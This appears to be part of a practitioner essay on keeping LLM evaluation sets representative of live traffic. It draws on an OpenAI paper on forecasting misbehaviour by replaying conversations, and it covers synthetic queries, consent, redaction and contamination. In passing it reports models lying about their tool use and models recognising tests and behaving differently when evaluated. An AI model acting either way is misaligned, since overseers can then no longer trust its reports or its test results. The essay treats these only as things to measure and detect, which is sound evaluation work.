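*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, provides better evidence on this question. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. An automated grader then measured how often the model misbehaved, for example by lying about its use of tools. The researchers used these rates as forecasts and, after the model's release, compared them with the rates in real traffic.

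Forecasts based on recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts based on WildChat, a public dataset whose queries date from 2023 and 2024. Some of this difference may be due to WildChat coming from a different service with different users, rather than to its age. Forecasts based on WildChat still correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more, so a team with no traffic of its own could reasonably start from public data like this.

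Ordinary conversations also gave better forecasts than difficult ones. In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Forecasts from ordinary traffic got the direction of the change right in 12 of them. Forecasts from prompts that had caused misbehaviour before got it right in seven, which is about chance. This is a good reason not to estimate live quality from cases collected through complaints.

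The study gives less support to constantly refreshing the evaluation set, however. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it did better on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real product, rather than from query shift. In the worst case, the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

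For an application that uses tools, reproducing the environment in which each query was asked may matter more than having the newest queries. If an online shop replays "When does my order arrive?" a month later, its order system will show that the parcel has already arrived. The team therefore has to store what each tool returned at the time. Even then, if the new version of the application calls a tool that the old one didn't, there will be no stored result for it to use.

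Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools for coding agents. At first, a second model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

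All these results concern rates of misbehaviour, not whether answers help users. There is little or no published evidence on whether a refreshed set predicts A/B test results better than the set it replaced, which is the comparison a product team would most want. A team that rotates its cases can find out by keeping the retired set for a year and scoring every release on both sets.

### Synthetic queries

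If the shop plans to launch a subscription service next month, it has no real queries about the service yet, but a language model can write some. The hamel.dev guide starts with a few dimensions along which queries vary, such as the type of issue, the customer's mood and whether they have contacted support before. Someone writes roughly 20 combinations of these by hand, and a model adds more. The model then turns each combination into a query in a separate step, which makes the phrasing less repetitive.

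Generating every possible combination covers rare cases but includes some that no customer would send. Prompting the model for combinations gives more realistic ones but misses rare cases. Once the application has live traffic, a team can sample combinations in the proportions in which they occur there, as Microsoft does with ProxyDrift.

Synthetic queries can reveal a failure but not how common it is. According to the guide, they are least reliable for specialised documents, for languages with little training data, and for groups of users that models may misrepresent. It makes sense to replace synthetic queries with real ones as audits find some.

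A model may also recognise artificial tests and behave differently. In the OpenAI study, a detector classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests. It classified 99% to 100% of conventional evaluations as tests, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

### Consent and privacy

Customers' messages contain names, addresses and sometimes much more sensitive details. The hamel.dev guide recommends first using real data from customers or test users who let the team read it, even if only a few agree. The second option is to work with experts who already have access, such as clinicians who correct a medical assistant's claims as part of their job. The third is to redact or edit the conversations, and the last resort is synthetic data.

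For its study, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data, and automatically removed identifying information. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Exclusions like these have the same effect as a missing query type, since a set without attachments can't be used to measure how well a model handles them.

People who refuse consent may also ask about different things than people who give it. If the rules allow a team to count query types across all traffic without anyone reading the conversations, the team can reweight the consenting users' queries to match the overall mix. Reweighting doesn't help with questions that only users who refuse consent ask.

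Redaction can make a test useless. If software blanks out the address in "send the other to my new address", the assistant can't complete the task. Replacing it with an invented address protects the customer and keeps the test intact. Redaction tools also miss some personal details, so someone allowed to see the originals should check the results. If a customer later asks the shop to delete their data, the team must be able to find any test case that came from it, which is another reason to record each case's origin.

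### Keeping test cases out of training

Live conversations are also useful for improving the application, but if the team tests on the same conversations, the score will be too high. A simple way to guard against this is to assign customers at random to a testing group or an improvement group before anyone reads their conversations. Splitting by conversation is weaker, because one customer may ask about the same parcel in three conversations, and those could be divided between the two groups.

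Contamination can happen even if the team never trains a model. An engineer might paste a test conversation into the prompt as an example, or someone might turn a test case's correct answer into a help article that the assistant retrieves. The shop should publish the article if it helps customers, but the test case then mainly measures whether the assistant can find the article.

The risk of contamination is greater for public tasks, which companies may include in their models' training data. Jain notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of public coding problems, after finding that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. The Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks because their solutions had become public. Cursor claims in its technical report that using internal sessions completely avoids contamination, while Jain claims only that it reduces the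 risk. Jain's claim seems safer for a company that also trains its models on live use. Commey suggests rewording test cases to see whether the score changes, and checking whether a model can recite them.

### How often to review

The hamel.dev guide suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh conversations every two to four weeks, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones each week in between. It also recommends an extra review after an incident, a new feature or a model change. These intervals come from practitioners' experience, not from an experiment.

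The test cases themselves can change more slowly. Suppose the shop's traffic takes a year to move from 80% lookups to 50%. The gap between the evaluation score and live quality then grows by 10.5 points, or about 2.6 points a quarter. A random set of 200 cases has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so replacing cases every month would correct errors too small for the set to measure. After a launch, though, subscription questions could go from nothing to a fifth of traffic within weeks. When an audit finds a query type missing from the set, the team should add cases right away instead of waiting for the next quarterly rotation.
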